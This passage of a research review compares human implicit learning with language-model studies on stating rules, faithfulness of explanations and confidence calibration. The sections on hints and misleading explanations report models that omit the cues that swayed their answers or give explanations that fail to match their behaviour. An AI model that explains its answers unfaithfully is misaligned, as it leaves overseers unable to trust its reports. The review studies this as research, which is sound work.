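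The confidence ratings also miss any faint confidence that people don't report, and Scott and Dienes concede that they can't rule this problem out. In the second experiment, messages told participants that they were underconfident and asked them to report even the faintest inkling, and the accuracy of their guesses then fell to chance. This result could mean that the ratings had been missing faint confidence, but Scott and Dienes think the messages made people trust smaller differences in familiarity. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the same messages told people they were underconfident and asked them to report more.

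The choice of confidence scale also affects the result. Tunney (2005), in *Sources of confidence judgments in implicit cognition*, found that people based their judgments both on whether a string was grammatical and on how similar it was to strings they had studied. When they rated confidence from 50% to 100%, the ratings followed grammaticality but not similarity. When they could only say "high" or "low", the ratings followed both. Tunney concludes that the coarse scale is more sensitive to low levels of awareness, and that participants may be conscious of everything they learn in these experiments. A correlation that is missing on a percentage scale might therefore appear on a two-option scale.

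A missing correlation is also weak evidence because small samples can fail to detect a real one. *Underpowered Samples, False Negatives, and Unconscious Learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2016) reviewed 73 studies of a different task, in which people find a target faster in cluttered displays that repeat. Researchers had often concluded that this learning was unconscious because people could not recognise the repeated displays significantly better than chance. The combined studies showed a small but clear effect of about 0.31 standard deviations in the tests of awareness. A study with 20 participants would detect an effect of that size only about a quarter of the time. Most of the failures to find awareness were what one would expect from small samples of slightly aware people.

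This objection is strongest against the zero-correlation criterion, which treats a null result as the finding. The guessing criterion requires guesses to beat chance, so a small sample makes it harder to meet. The worry about unreported confidence still applies to the guessing criterion.

Shanks and colleagues also proposed that a single store of familiarity could produce the whole pattern. If judgments and reports both draw on it but each picks up its own random error, they will sometimes differ even though there is only one kind of knowledge. Scott and Dienes answer that random error does not explain why validity should add to familiarity mainly for answers that people attribute to rules or memory, and mainly after a deliberate search. That is a fair point, and their finding held broadly across three experiments, although in the third only the answers attributed to rules still showed it.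 The finding supports a difference between knowledge from familiarity and knowledge from deliberate hypotheses, but it is much weaker evidence that people were unaware of the first kind. By Scott and Dienes's own account, people were often aware of the feeling of familiarity and unaware only that it was a good guide.

### Invented reasons

The figures for each basis assume that people correctly report what they based their answers on, and people often don't. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one. They talked about the quality of the stockings when giving their reasons. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when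 the experimenters suggested it.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices using general ideas about why people choose things, rather than by observing how they made the choice. In several of their studies, outsiders who only heard a description of the situation gave the same reasons as the people who had been in it. Such a reason can be correct if the usual cause happens to be the actual one, but that doesn't show that the person found it by introspection. A fluent explanation may also have nothing to do with how the person reached the answer.

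That makes the row for "rules" in Scott and Dienes's first experiment harder to interpret. After merely looking, people who claimed a rule were right 63% of the time, almost exactly as often as people who claimed a hunch. Scott and Dienes recorded which basis people chose but did not score the rules. Some of those rules could therefore be explanations that participants supplied for choices they had already made by familiarity, in which case having a reason did not improve their accuracy.

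### What confidence is made of

Much research on memory suggests that people infer their confidence from clues rather than by inspecting their knowledge directly. In *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, Asher Koriat (1997) had people learn pairs of words and predict how well they would remember each one. He distinguishes clues in the material, such as how closely two words are related, from clues in the conditions of study, such as how many times a pair appeared. People also use clues from their own experience of learning, such as how easily a word comes to mind. Predictions based on these clues are accurate only to the extent that the clues are related to later recall.

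In four experiments, the difficulty of a pair affected people's predictions and their recall about equally. Repetition and study time affected recall more than predictions, so people gave these conditions too little weight. Practice made people increasingly underconfident, which worsened calibration, but it improved how well their predictions separated the pairs they would remember from the ones they would forget. Koriat attributes the improvement to people relying more on clues from their own experience. Familiarity in the grammar experiments is a similar clue. People can use it without knowing why a string feels familiar, just as they can predict that they will remember a word because it came quickly, without knowing why it did.

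How much a confident intuition can be trusted depends on where the person learned it. Daniel Kahneman had studied errors in expert judgment, while Gary Klein had studied experts, such as fireground commanders, whose snap decisions were often good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where they disagreed and found that they largely agreed. They conclude that a confident intuition deserves trust when the environment contains signs that reliably predict what happens and the person has had the chance to learn those signs through practice with good feedback. A fire commander can meet both conditions, but someone making long-term forecasts of share prices or political events usually meets neither.

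Participants in a grammar experiment fall somewhere in between. Their environment is perfectly regular, because a fixed grammar produced every valid string. But they practice for only a few minutes and, in most of these studies, are not told whether their answers are right. Under these conditions, the modest gap in accuracy between their intuitions and their guesses is about what one would expect.

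Kahneman and Klein hold that those conditions need checking however strong the feeling is. Kahneman recalls assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army by watching them in a group exercise. He and his colleagues formed firm impressions of who would lead well, but their forecasts were barely better than chance. After learning this, they felt just as certain about their next set of impressions.

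## Whether models can state the rules behind their answers

People in the grammar experiments sorted letter strings better than chance but could explain only part of how they did it. Sherburn and colleagues looked for a similar gap in language models. They did most of the work by June 2023, so the models they tested are now old, but it is still the clearest example of a model that sorts well and can't explain how.

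### Sorting without explaining

The ArticulateRules dataset contains 29 kinds of rule, such as "starts with the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". For each rule, a model labels strings as true or false, picks the correct rule from two options, and writes the rule in its own words.

In one experiment, Sherburn and colleagues put 64 labelled strings in the prompt. They averaged each model's scores over the three rules on which it labelled ordinary strings most accurately. Altered strings contain changes such as a misspelled key word. Curie is a smaller model from the GPT-3 series.

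| Model | Labels, ordinary strings | Labels, altered strings | Rule from two options | Rule in own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

GPT-3 labelled strings almost as accurately as GPT-4, but it did no better than chance at picking the rule from two options. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model can state the rule. GPT-4's 72% comes from its three best rules, so it is probably higher than GPT-4 would score on the whole dataset.

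Fine-tuning gave a starker result. With only examples in the prompt, GPT-3 passed 90% accuracy on just 5 of the 29 rules. Training it on 300 labelled examples raised that to 20. Sherburn and colleagues took the ten rules on which it now had perfect accuracy and trained it on 500 more examples with altered strings. It then scored above 90% on both ordinary and altered strings for all ten rules, but in 200 attempts it never wrote a correct rule. Even when choosing the correct rule from two options, it beat chance on only about half of the rules.

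They then trained the model on correct explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still scored zero on seven of the ten and above 15% on only one.

The model may have had trouble stating the rules partly because it hadn't quite learned them. Sherburn and colleagues checked this by leaving one type of alteration out of the training at a time. When they left out inserted instructions, accuracy on that type passed 90% for all ten rules. The same was true of six rules for inserted spaces and only three for added formatting symbols. The model's labels could therefore depart from the intended rule on some unfamiliar alterations, and for some rules there may have been no short sentence that described what the model did. Training on one-word labels could also have made the model worse at writing sentences, but that can't be the main cause because GPT-3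 stated rules badly before any fine-tuning.

### Correct answers from unexpected rules

Newer models can usually state some rule, but it may not be the one the experimenter had in mind. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC. These reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles that each show a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The models received each grid as a table of numbers, with each number standing for a colour, and returned a rule along with the finished grid.

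The researchers read the rules and sorted them by whether they captured the intended idea, fit the examples in some other way, or didn't fit the examples. When it could also run Python code, o3 got 76% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about the same share for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. People also saw pictures instead of numbers, which may have kept them from using some of the shortcuts.

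In one puzzle, where numbers stand for colours, the intended rule is to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This gives the right colour, but only because of how the colours happen to be numbered.

Most of these odd rules count as successful articulation, because a stated rule only has to fit the model's own behaviour. Beger and colleagues compared rules with grids by hand, and the grid followed the rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. Claude seems to have solved the puzzle in a strange way and then reported how it did so, which is useful to a reader who wants to catch shortcuts. The study is good evidence that a model can answer correctly without finding the intended rule, but much weaker evidence that reasoning models can't explain their answers.

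Unlike the fine-tuned GPT-3 or a person who sorts strings by feel, a reasoning model can also work out a rule in its chain of thought and then repeat it from that text. But the rule may change from one attempt to the next. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, and the model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54–56% of them.

### Made-up languages

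*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) came closer to the human experiments. Ma and Xu tested two OpenAI models, the non-reasoning model gpt-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, on three tasks that psychologists had designed for people learning artificial languages, then questioned the models afterwards.

The first task used nine invented nouns. In one version, five formed the plural with "-ka" and the other four each had a different ending. The models then had to supply plurals for six new nouns. gpt-4o used "-ka" in 42% of its answers and o3-mini in 76%, while adults in the original experiment had used it in 65%. When Ma and Xu asked the models how they had decided, o3-mini named "-ka" as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs. gpt-4o mentioned a regular pattern in 6 of 15 runs but never identified the ending correctly, sometimes treating "-ka" and "-po" as equally regular.

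Gpt-4o favoured an ending that it couldn't identify, which looks like a small version of the human gap. But it added "-ka" less than half the time, so it wasn't really following the rule "add -ka", and its vague answer may be a fair description of inconsistent behaviour.

In the second task, each sentence had two phrases, each with a marker word followed by a content word, and particular markers went with particular content words. After reading 24 sentences, the models judged 96 more, half of them grammatical. gpt-4o never accepted an ungrammatical sentence, including those with mismatched pairs, but it could not say which markers went with which words, and it failed to correct the mismatched pairs when asked. It also rejected about 40% of the grammatical sentences, so it may have been rejecting anything too unlike the 24 sentences it had read, which wouldn't require knowing the pairings.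 Its judgments therefore don't establish that it knew the pairings but couldn't state them.

o3-mini called nearly every sentence incorrect, which made it right about half the time. In many runs it reported having no general rule and comparing each sentence with the ones it had read. One run described its answers as "an overall impression rather than an explicit, rule-based system". This sounds like a person reporting an intuition, but here the intuition was worth very little. The account of matching sentences to memorised examples does fit what the model did, so o3-mini explained a bad method fairly well.

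The third task used letter strings from two finite-state grammars, much like Reber's. The models judged 120 strings with feedback and then answered seven questions, such as which letters tend to come first and which tend to follow an X. Both models improved with practice. They labelled strings from the simpler grammar more accurately and answered more of the questions about it correctly, as people had. On this task, then, the models' accuracy and their ability to report what they had learned rose together. However, the questions covered only letter positions and short sequences, and nobody asked the models to state the grammar. Knowledge of positions and short sequences was enough to explain much of people's performance in such experiments.

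### The "inarticulate gap"

A much larger study, Chen and Jumelet's *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), tested models on grammar in natural languages, using 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in a single inflection, as in "many details remain" and "many details remains". They checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Separately, they showed it both sentences and asked which was correct. They call the difference between the two scores the inarticulate gap. The table shows results for the largest post-trained model they tested from each family.

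| Model | From sentence probabilities | From answers to the question | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.2% | 57.3% | 21.9 |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 74.6% | 54.8% | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 78.1% | 68.7% | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5% | 74.0% | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82.4% | 80.5% | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76.1% | 82.3% | −6.2 |

The name "inarticulate gap" is a little misleading, because models are asked only which sentence is correct, not why. Native speakers who can spot every mistake but can't state any rules would have no inarticulate gap. Both scores measure how well a model judges which sentence is correct, and the gap between them shows that a model's reply can leave out information that its probabilities contain. A model's statement of a rule could also leave out such information, but this experiment didn't test that.

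Part of the gap comes from unfamiliarity with the format. Base models, which have had no post-training, also show the gap. Among post-trained Gemma 3 models, the gap in the seven languages with the most text online shrinks from 23 points for the smallest model to 4 for the largest. In languages with little text online, the gap is small for models of every size, because they have learned too little of the grammar for a large gap to appear.

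Gemma 4's gap turned negative partly because post-training lowered its score from sentence probabilities from 85.6% to 76.1%. Its answers to the question were also the most accurate of any post-trained model in the table. Chen and Jumelet switched off the models' thinking modes, so their results don't show whether a chain of thought would close the gap.

### Correct rules, wrong answers

A model can also state a rule correctly and fail to follow it. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose rules for four kinds of puzzle. A separate program applied each rule to the examples and kept the best one, and GPT-4 then revised that rule based on the examples where it failed.

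MiniSCAN puzzles involve translating commands from a made-up language after seeing 14 examples. When GPT-4 proposed five candidate rules per round for up to three rounds, a program applying its rules solved 85% of the puzzles completely. When GPT-4 applied its own rules, the share fell to almost zero. When it answered directly, without stating a rule, it got 62% of individual commands right but solved no puzzle completely.

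If GPT-4 can write a rule that it can't follow, then writing rules and producing answers must be at least partly separate abilities. Even when a model writes a correct rule after giving its labels, it may not have used that rule to produce them.

Beger and colleagues saw something similar when they gave models the ConceptARC puzzles as images. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. Gemini stated the rule for 24% and produced the right grid for 6%. The models often misread the size of a grid, so they could identify the rule and still draw the wrong grid. Trusting Gemini's grids because its explanations were good would therefore often have been a mistake.

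### Why a model might fail to state its rule

How a question is asked can affect how much of its knowledge a model shows. The fine-tuned GPT-3 never wrote a correct rule, but it picked the correct one more often than chance for about half of the rules, so it may have had some information that it didn't express when writing freely. Sherburn and colleagues caution that it may simply have picked the option that looked more like the strings. Wording also affects the probabilities that models assign to sentences. In Chen and Jumelet's study, starting each test sentence with a short phrase in the same language, such as the equivalent of "this is a sentence in German", raised the post-trained models' average accuracy from 78.3% to 80.6%, with larger gains for languages with little text online.

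Results also depend on how explanations are graded. Sherburn and colleagues used GPT-4 because reading every explanation would have taken too long, though they checked its grading first. Beger and colleagues graded by hand, and when four of them independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed on about 85%. That is decent agreement, but small differences between models could still depend on who graded them. The choice of standard probably matters more. Claude's rule about the second smallest number fails when judged against the intended rule but passes when judged against the model's own behaviour.

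A third difficulty is that several rules may fit the same examples, so a model that states a different rule from the experimenter's may have learned that rule instead. Sherburn and colleagues tried their own puzzles and found that people needed at least 16 ordinary examples to work out all the rules. When two rules give the same answer for every test string, researchers have to look for evidence in the network's internal computation, which they have studied for addition.

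Because of these problems, it is hard to conclude from a wrong explanation alone that a model has no better one to give. The evidence for this is still fairly convincing for the fine-tuned GPT-3, which failed in several formats and after training on correct explanations. The evidence from gpt-4o's plurals is much weaker.

### Reports that match behaviour

Other experiments have found models that describe their own decisions quite well. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. The options in each choice differed on five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The character preferred the option $o$ with the higher score,

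$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that the character gives to it. Plunkett and colleagues drew the weights at random between −100 and 100 and never showed them to the models, which saw only 50 choices per character.

They then had the models make new choices and worked out from these which weights the models were using. Those weights correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the random weights used in training, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the same models' reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense therefore can't explain the result, and it wouldn't help much in guessing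 the weights because a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for the other half. It also raised the correlations for preferences that nobody had trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80.

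This contrasts sharply with the result for GPT-3, which also learned from examples without seeing the rule. GPT-4o's much greater capability probably explains some of the difference. Its task was also easier, because Plunkett and colleagues named the five attributes. GPT-4o only had to judge how much each one mattered, while GPT-3 had to work out what mattered. Reports can also correlate with the true weights when they are only roughly right. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so any one reported weight could be far off.

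Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models found these weights by introspection. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's preferences without drawing on the process that makes its choices.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanations help someone predict its answers. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Another model, the predictor, then guessed how the first model would answer a similar question, for example about a patient who differed in age and cholesterol. It guessed once without the explanation and once after seeing it.

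Their measure is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) compares a predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%.

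Across 7,000 pairs of questions and five predictors, every model's explanations helped on average, with NSG between 11% and 37%. This is better than earlier work had suggested. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites a 2023 study in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but an explanation's persuasiveness was unrelated to how well it helped them predict the model. Newer models may explain the difference, though Mayne and colleagues also used a different kind of test question and compared each prediction with one made without the explanation.

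A sensible explanation might help a predictor no matter which model wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation did better by 2 to 4 points of NSG, depending on the model family. Explanations from other models provided most of the benefit, and the remaining difference bears on whether models have privileged access to their own reasons.

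Even the best explanations eliminated only about a third of the predictors' errors. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could have reached an NSG of 78%, while predictors given its explanations reached 36%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

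Depending on the model, 5–15% of explanations were misleading, leaving all five predictors wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, explaining that it followed a principle of not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved. But most of the features that led to misleading explanations were not sensitive ones. For predictions of income, for example, changes in education and occupation led to more misleading explanations than changes in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly had difficulty putting their reasoning into words, and weren't hiding bias.

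Both of these favourable studies used decisions based on a short list of named features. A model that has read "age: 60" can easily mention age. Strings of letters and invented nouns have no such labels, and people, too, have the most trouble explaining their answers on tasks that use them. The results so far fit the idea that models explain decisions better when the input names the relevant features, but no experiment here compared the two kinds of task in the same model.

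### Hints that models leave out

In another group of tests, the experimenter adds a cue to the prompt, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. According to Mayne and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. If the model switches to X without mentioning the professor, its explanation has left out something that changed the answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers left out the position of the stockings. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models also fail to acknowledge such hints in their chains of thought.

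Later experiments show that models sometimes leave a hint out of their answers even though they can report it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its final answer. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither place. Only these last cases resemble those of people who are unaware of what influenced them, and even then the model might have mentioned the hint if asked.

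A chain of thought can also stay much the same when the answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs that reached the same answer, and usually only the final attribution differed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. If nearly the same text can lead to either answer, it probably doesn't fully explain why the model chose one over the other.

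Mayne and colleagues argue that these tests are becoming less useful because the strongest models no longer follow the cues. Claude Opus 4 began to ignore them reliably, and Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test still works on open-weight models, where the cues influenced thousands of answers. A model that ignores the cues may still be unable to explain its other answers, so passing this test is little evidence that it can explain its answers in general.

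### Which of these studies recorded confidence

Most of these experiments compared answers with explanations without measuring the model's confidence. Plunkett and colleagues left confidence out deliberately. They point out that accurate confidence shows that a model knows whether its answers are right, perhaps by inferring this from the answers themselves, but not that it knows how it produced them. The first is judgment knowledge and the second is structural knowledge, so accurate reports of decision weights don't imply accurate confidence, or the reverse.

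Chen and Jumelet's sentence probabilities provide something close to a confidence score, though they didn't ask for confidence either. The margin between the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair shows how strongly a model favours one over the other. They took the pairs that a base model got right and looked at which ones the post-trained version got wrong. The base model's margin had been smaller on those pairs, and it separated them from the pairs that stayed right with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.82, depending on the model family. So probabilities can help identify the judgments that post-training is more likely to make wrong, in a task where nobody has stated a rule. But the margins came from one version of the model and the errors from another, so the result doesn't measure how well either version's confidence tracks its own accuracy.

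*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* had models report their own certainty and tested whether those reports agreed with a separate predictor. It did not test whether the reported certainty was higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Only Mayne and colleagues related stated confidence to the quality of explanations. In some initial experiments, they found that models' explanations helped predictors more when the models expressed higher confidence. If this holds up, low confidence may also indicate a poor explanation. They did not compare confidence with whether the answer was right, so the result doesn't show whether confidence still tracks accuracy when the explanation is unhelpful. Most of their datasets include correct answers, so they could be used to compare how sensitive confidence is to correctness, at matched accuracy, for answers with and without helpful explanations.

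## How well confidence predicts accuracy in tests of model behaviour

Most studies of model confidence use trivia or exam questions with known answers and never ask the model to explain its answers. They show how well confidence predicts accuracy in general, but only a few test something close to a model that answers well by a method it can't state.

The earliest of these results concern token probability. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported that the probability a model gives to its chosen option on a multiple-choice question is a reasonable guide to how often that option is right. They also had models judge their own written answers as true or false, and used the probability of "True" as the measure of confidence. Xiong and colleagues (2023) had models state their confidence, and found the stated numbers less accurate than token probability. *What Large Language Models Know and What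 People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites both studies and reports that prompts calling for step-by-step reasoning gave better calibration than just asking for a number. The models in these studies are long out of date, but later studies still tend to find that stated confidence predicts accuracy less well than token probability.

### Stated confidence that hardly varies

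Stated confidence cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones if it is the same for every answer. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 to judge whether each of 250 arguments was logically valid. The models were right about two thirds of the time. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo then reported 100% confidence in every answer, so their AUROC was exactly 0.5. Mistral reported 100% for 79% of its answers and 95% for the rest.

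On 187 questions about cause and effect, the ratings varied more. GPT-4o was right on 80% of the answers it rated at 95% confidence or higher and on 60% of the others. Treating these as two levels of confidence gives it an AUROC of about 0.61. The same calculation gives 0.54 for Mistral and 0.50 for GPT-4-turbo, which was right 72% of the time when it reported high confidence and 71% when it didn't.

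Pawitan and Holmes also measured confidence without a number, by telling each model to think again and recording whether it kept its answer. The answers that models kept were more often right than the ones they changed. But on the questions about cause and effect, Mistral kept only 13% of its answers after "Please think again carefully". It kept 98% when the experimenters first asked about its confidence, then told it that they always ask for a double-check as part of the request to think again. Whether a model keeps its answer therefore depends a great deal on how it interprets the request, and only partly on whether the answer is right.

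### Token probability on trivia questions

Token probability separates right answers from wrong ones much better, at least on factual questions. Cacioli tested four small open models on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of questions with short factual answers. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, giving 224,000 answers. The table shows results at a temperature of 1. The last two columns give normalised metacognitive information, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes.

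| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Uncertainty removed, TriviaQA | Uncertainty removed, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 0.85 | 30.0% | 14.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.0% | 0.79 | 20.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 58.4% | 0.83 | 26.3% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 0.76 | 15.1% | 10.8% |

All four models answered the same questions, and the least accurate one had the highest AUROC, so easier questions can't explain the ranking. Post-training doesn't explain it well either, because the base version of Llama 3 had more informative confidence than the post-trained version on TriviaQA but slightly less informative confidence on Natural Questions.

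For every model, confidence was least informative on science and technology questions. Raising the temperature lowered accuracy, but for three of the four models it barely changed how informative confidence was.

An earlier version of the study found that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. This pattern came partly from a marking error. The automatic scorer often rejected answers that contained the right name inside a longer sentence, and for one model it rejected 53% of the answers that human judges accepted. Correcting this raised Mistral's accuracy by 13.3 points and moved it from first to third of the four models in how informative its confidence was. The rank correlation between this measure and accuracy weakened from −1 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and to zero on Natural Questions. With only four models, even −0.80 is weak evidence of a relationship. Any AUROC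 depends on how the answers were marked, especially when a right answer can take several forms.

### Judgments that people would make by feel

Recalling a fact is a different skill from applying a rule. Servajean and Servajean used tasks that are closer to the grammar experiments, because they require a judgment about each new sentence. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They then rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Telling speech from writing is probably the best match of the three for unexplained skill, since readers can often tell the difference without being able to explain how.

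M-ratios were between 0.5 and 1 in every combination of model and task, meaning that stated confidence reflected more than half of the available evidence but not all of it. So these models had a usable sense of which judgments were right. GPT-5 was far better than the others on the missing "the", with a d' more than twice as large. Its M-ratio was also higher, but by too little to make it clearly better in practice at using its evidence to judge its own answers.

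The ratings were still crude. Outside the sentiment task, the models used only part of the scale, and Mistral used essentially two points of it. On the sentiment task, the few answers that DeepSeek and Mistral rated at the lowest confidence were right less than half of the time, so reversing them would have improved accuracy. The guessing criterion is met when people score above chance on answers they call guesses, and these models showed no such hidden skill.

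The tests did not require the models to explain how they distinguished speech from writing. The results therefore show that confidence can track accuracy in this kind of task, but not that it does so when a model cannot explain its answers or explains them incorrectly.

### Labels learned from examples in the prompt

An experiment on electricity forecasts roughly resembles the invented case of the model that learned to label letter strings from sixty examples in its prompt. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a conventional forecasting program to predict a household's weekly consumption. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then predicted how large each forecast's error would be, choosing from four categories. In one version, the models were first given the five preceding weeks with the correct category marked.

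The models were right 36% of the time when the examples came without written explanations and 40% when they came with them, a difference too uncertain to show that explanations helped. Nearly half of the weeks in the data fell into the same category, so a model that always chose that category would have been right more often than the models were in either case. Mean confidence was 3.57 out of 5 in both cases. The models had not learned the labelling well enough to show skill without explanation. Their results look more like moderate confidence without much skill, although a five-point rating can't be compared directly with a percentage.

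A limited search found no experiment that recorded a model's accuracy, its stated rule and its confidence on the same items, though one may exist.

### Answers with and without written steps

Without such an experiment, researchers can at least stop a model from writing anything before it answers, so it has no written reasoning to draw on when judging the answer. The model may still be able to explain the answer by stating the right rule if someone asks afterwards. Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee an explanation either, because a chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer, as it did when models failed to mention hints. Written steps also tend to raise accuracy, which can raise the AUROC by itself.

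Token probability still predicts accuracy when a model answers without writing out steps. In the study by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions with a single letter, and their token probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.75. The researchers had picked questions with a fairly even spread of token probabilities, so the figure would probably differ on an ordinary exam.

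Stated confidence is a worse guide to accuracy on arithmetic. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The model's expected calibration error was 0.75, and the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.53, barely better than chance. An overconfident model can only have a calibration error that large if it gets at most a quarter of the problems right. GPT-4.1 mini can do far better than that when it writes out its working, so it probably had to answer without any.

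The model could nevertheless partly predict which problems it would solve. In another test, it was shown two problems, asked to choose the one it was more likely to get right, and then asked to answer both. When it got only one right, it had chosen that one 75% of the time, whereas its numerical confidence ratings barely predicted which it would be. On harder exam questions, its choices were nearly as poor as its ratings, at 55%.

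Reports conflict on the effect of adding written steps. Pawitan and Holmes used Self-Discover, in which the model picks suitable ways of reasoning from a list, builds a plan from them and follows it. GPT-4-turbo and Mistral then became much less likely to abandon their answers, while GPT-4o behaved about as before. Accuracy improved only slightly, so at least some of the added firmness may have been unjustified. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), cites work by Lu and colleagues in which reasoning models made up facts with high confidence and reinforced the errors when they tried to reflect.

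The comparison between GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, and DeepSeek with its thinking mode off is a little more informative, because the M-ratio adjusts for differences in task performance. GPT-5's M-ratio was higher by 0.16 on sentiment and 0.21 on speech and writing. DeepSeek's M-ratio was still above 0.5 on both, so a model doesn't need a long chain of thought to have useful confidence. It is still unclear how much reasoning helps, because the two models differ in many other ways and Mistral did about as well as GPT-5 on sentiment.

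### Where the ability comes from

If one model remembers its answers and another works them out from a document in the prompt, their confidence may not be equally trustworthy, even if they are right equally often. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (ICML 2026) compares models whose ability researchers have limited in different ways. Some are smaller, some store their weights with less numerical precision, some have lost part of their memory, and some have their reasoning cut short. Others answer from evidence supplied to them.

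Models with similar accuracy often differed sharply in calibration and overconfidence. Partial or outdated memory produced much more overconfidence than either complete ignorance or reasoning from evidence. The study also describes narrow ranges of damage in which a model had lost much of its ability but stayed highly confident.

This makes it risky to apply results from trivia to rules that a model can't state. A model that has learned a labelling from examples in its prompt can still use those examples as evidence, so it might resemble the models that answer from a document. A fine-tuned model has only its altered weights, so it may be more like a model with a partial memory. Both comparisons are guesses, and overconfidence concerns calibration rather than sensitivity anyway.

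### Whether models act on their confidence

A model might produce a plausible number when asked for its confidence but never use it. Letting the model decline to answer tests this without asking it to describe itself. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 difficult factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. Most of the models replied with a single digit and wrote no reasoning.

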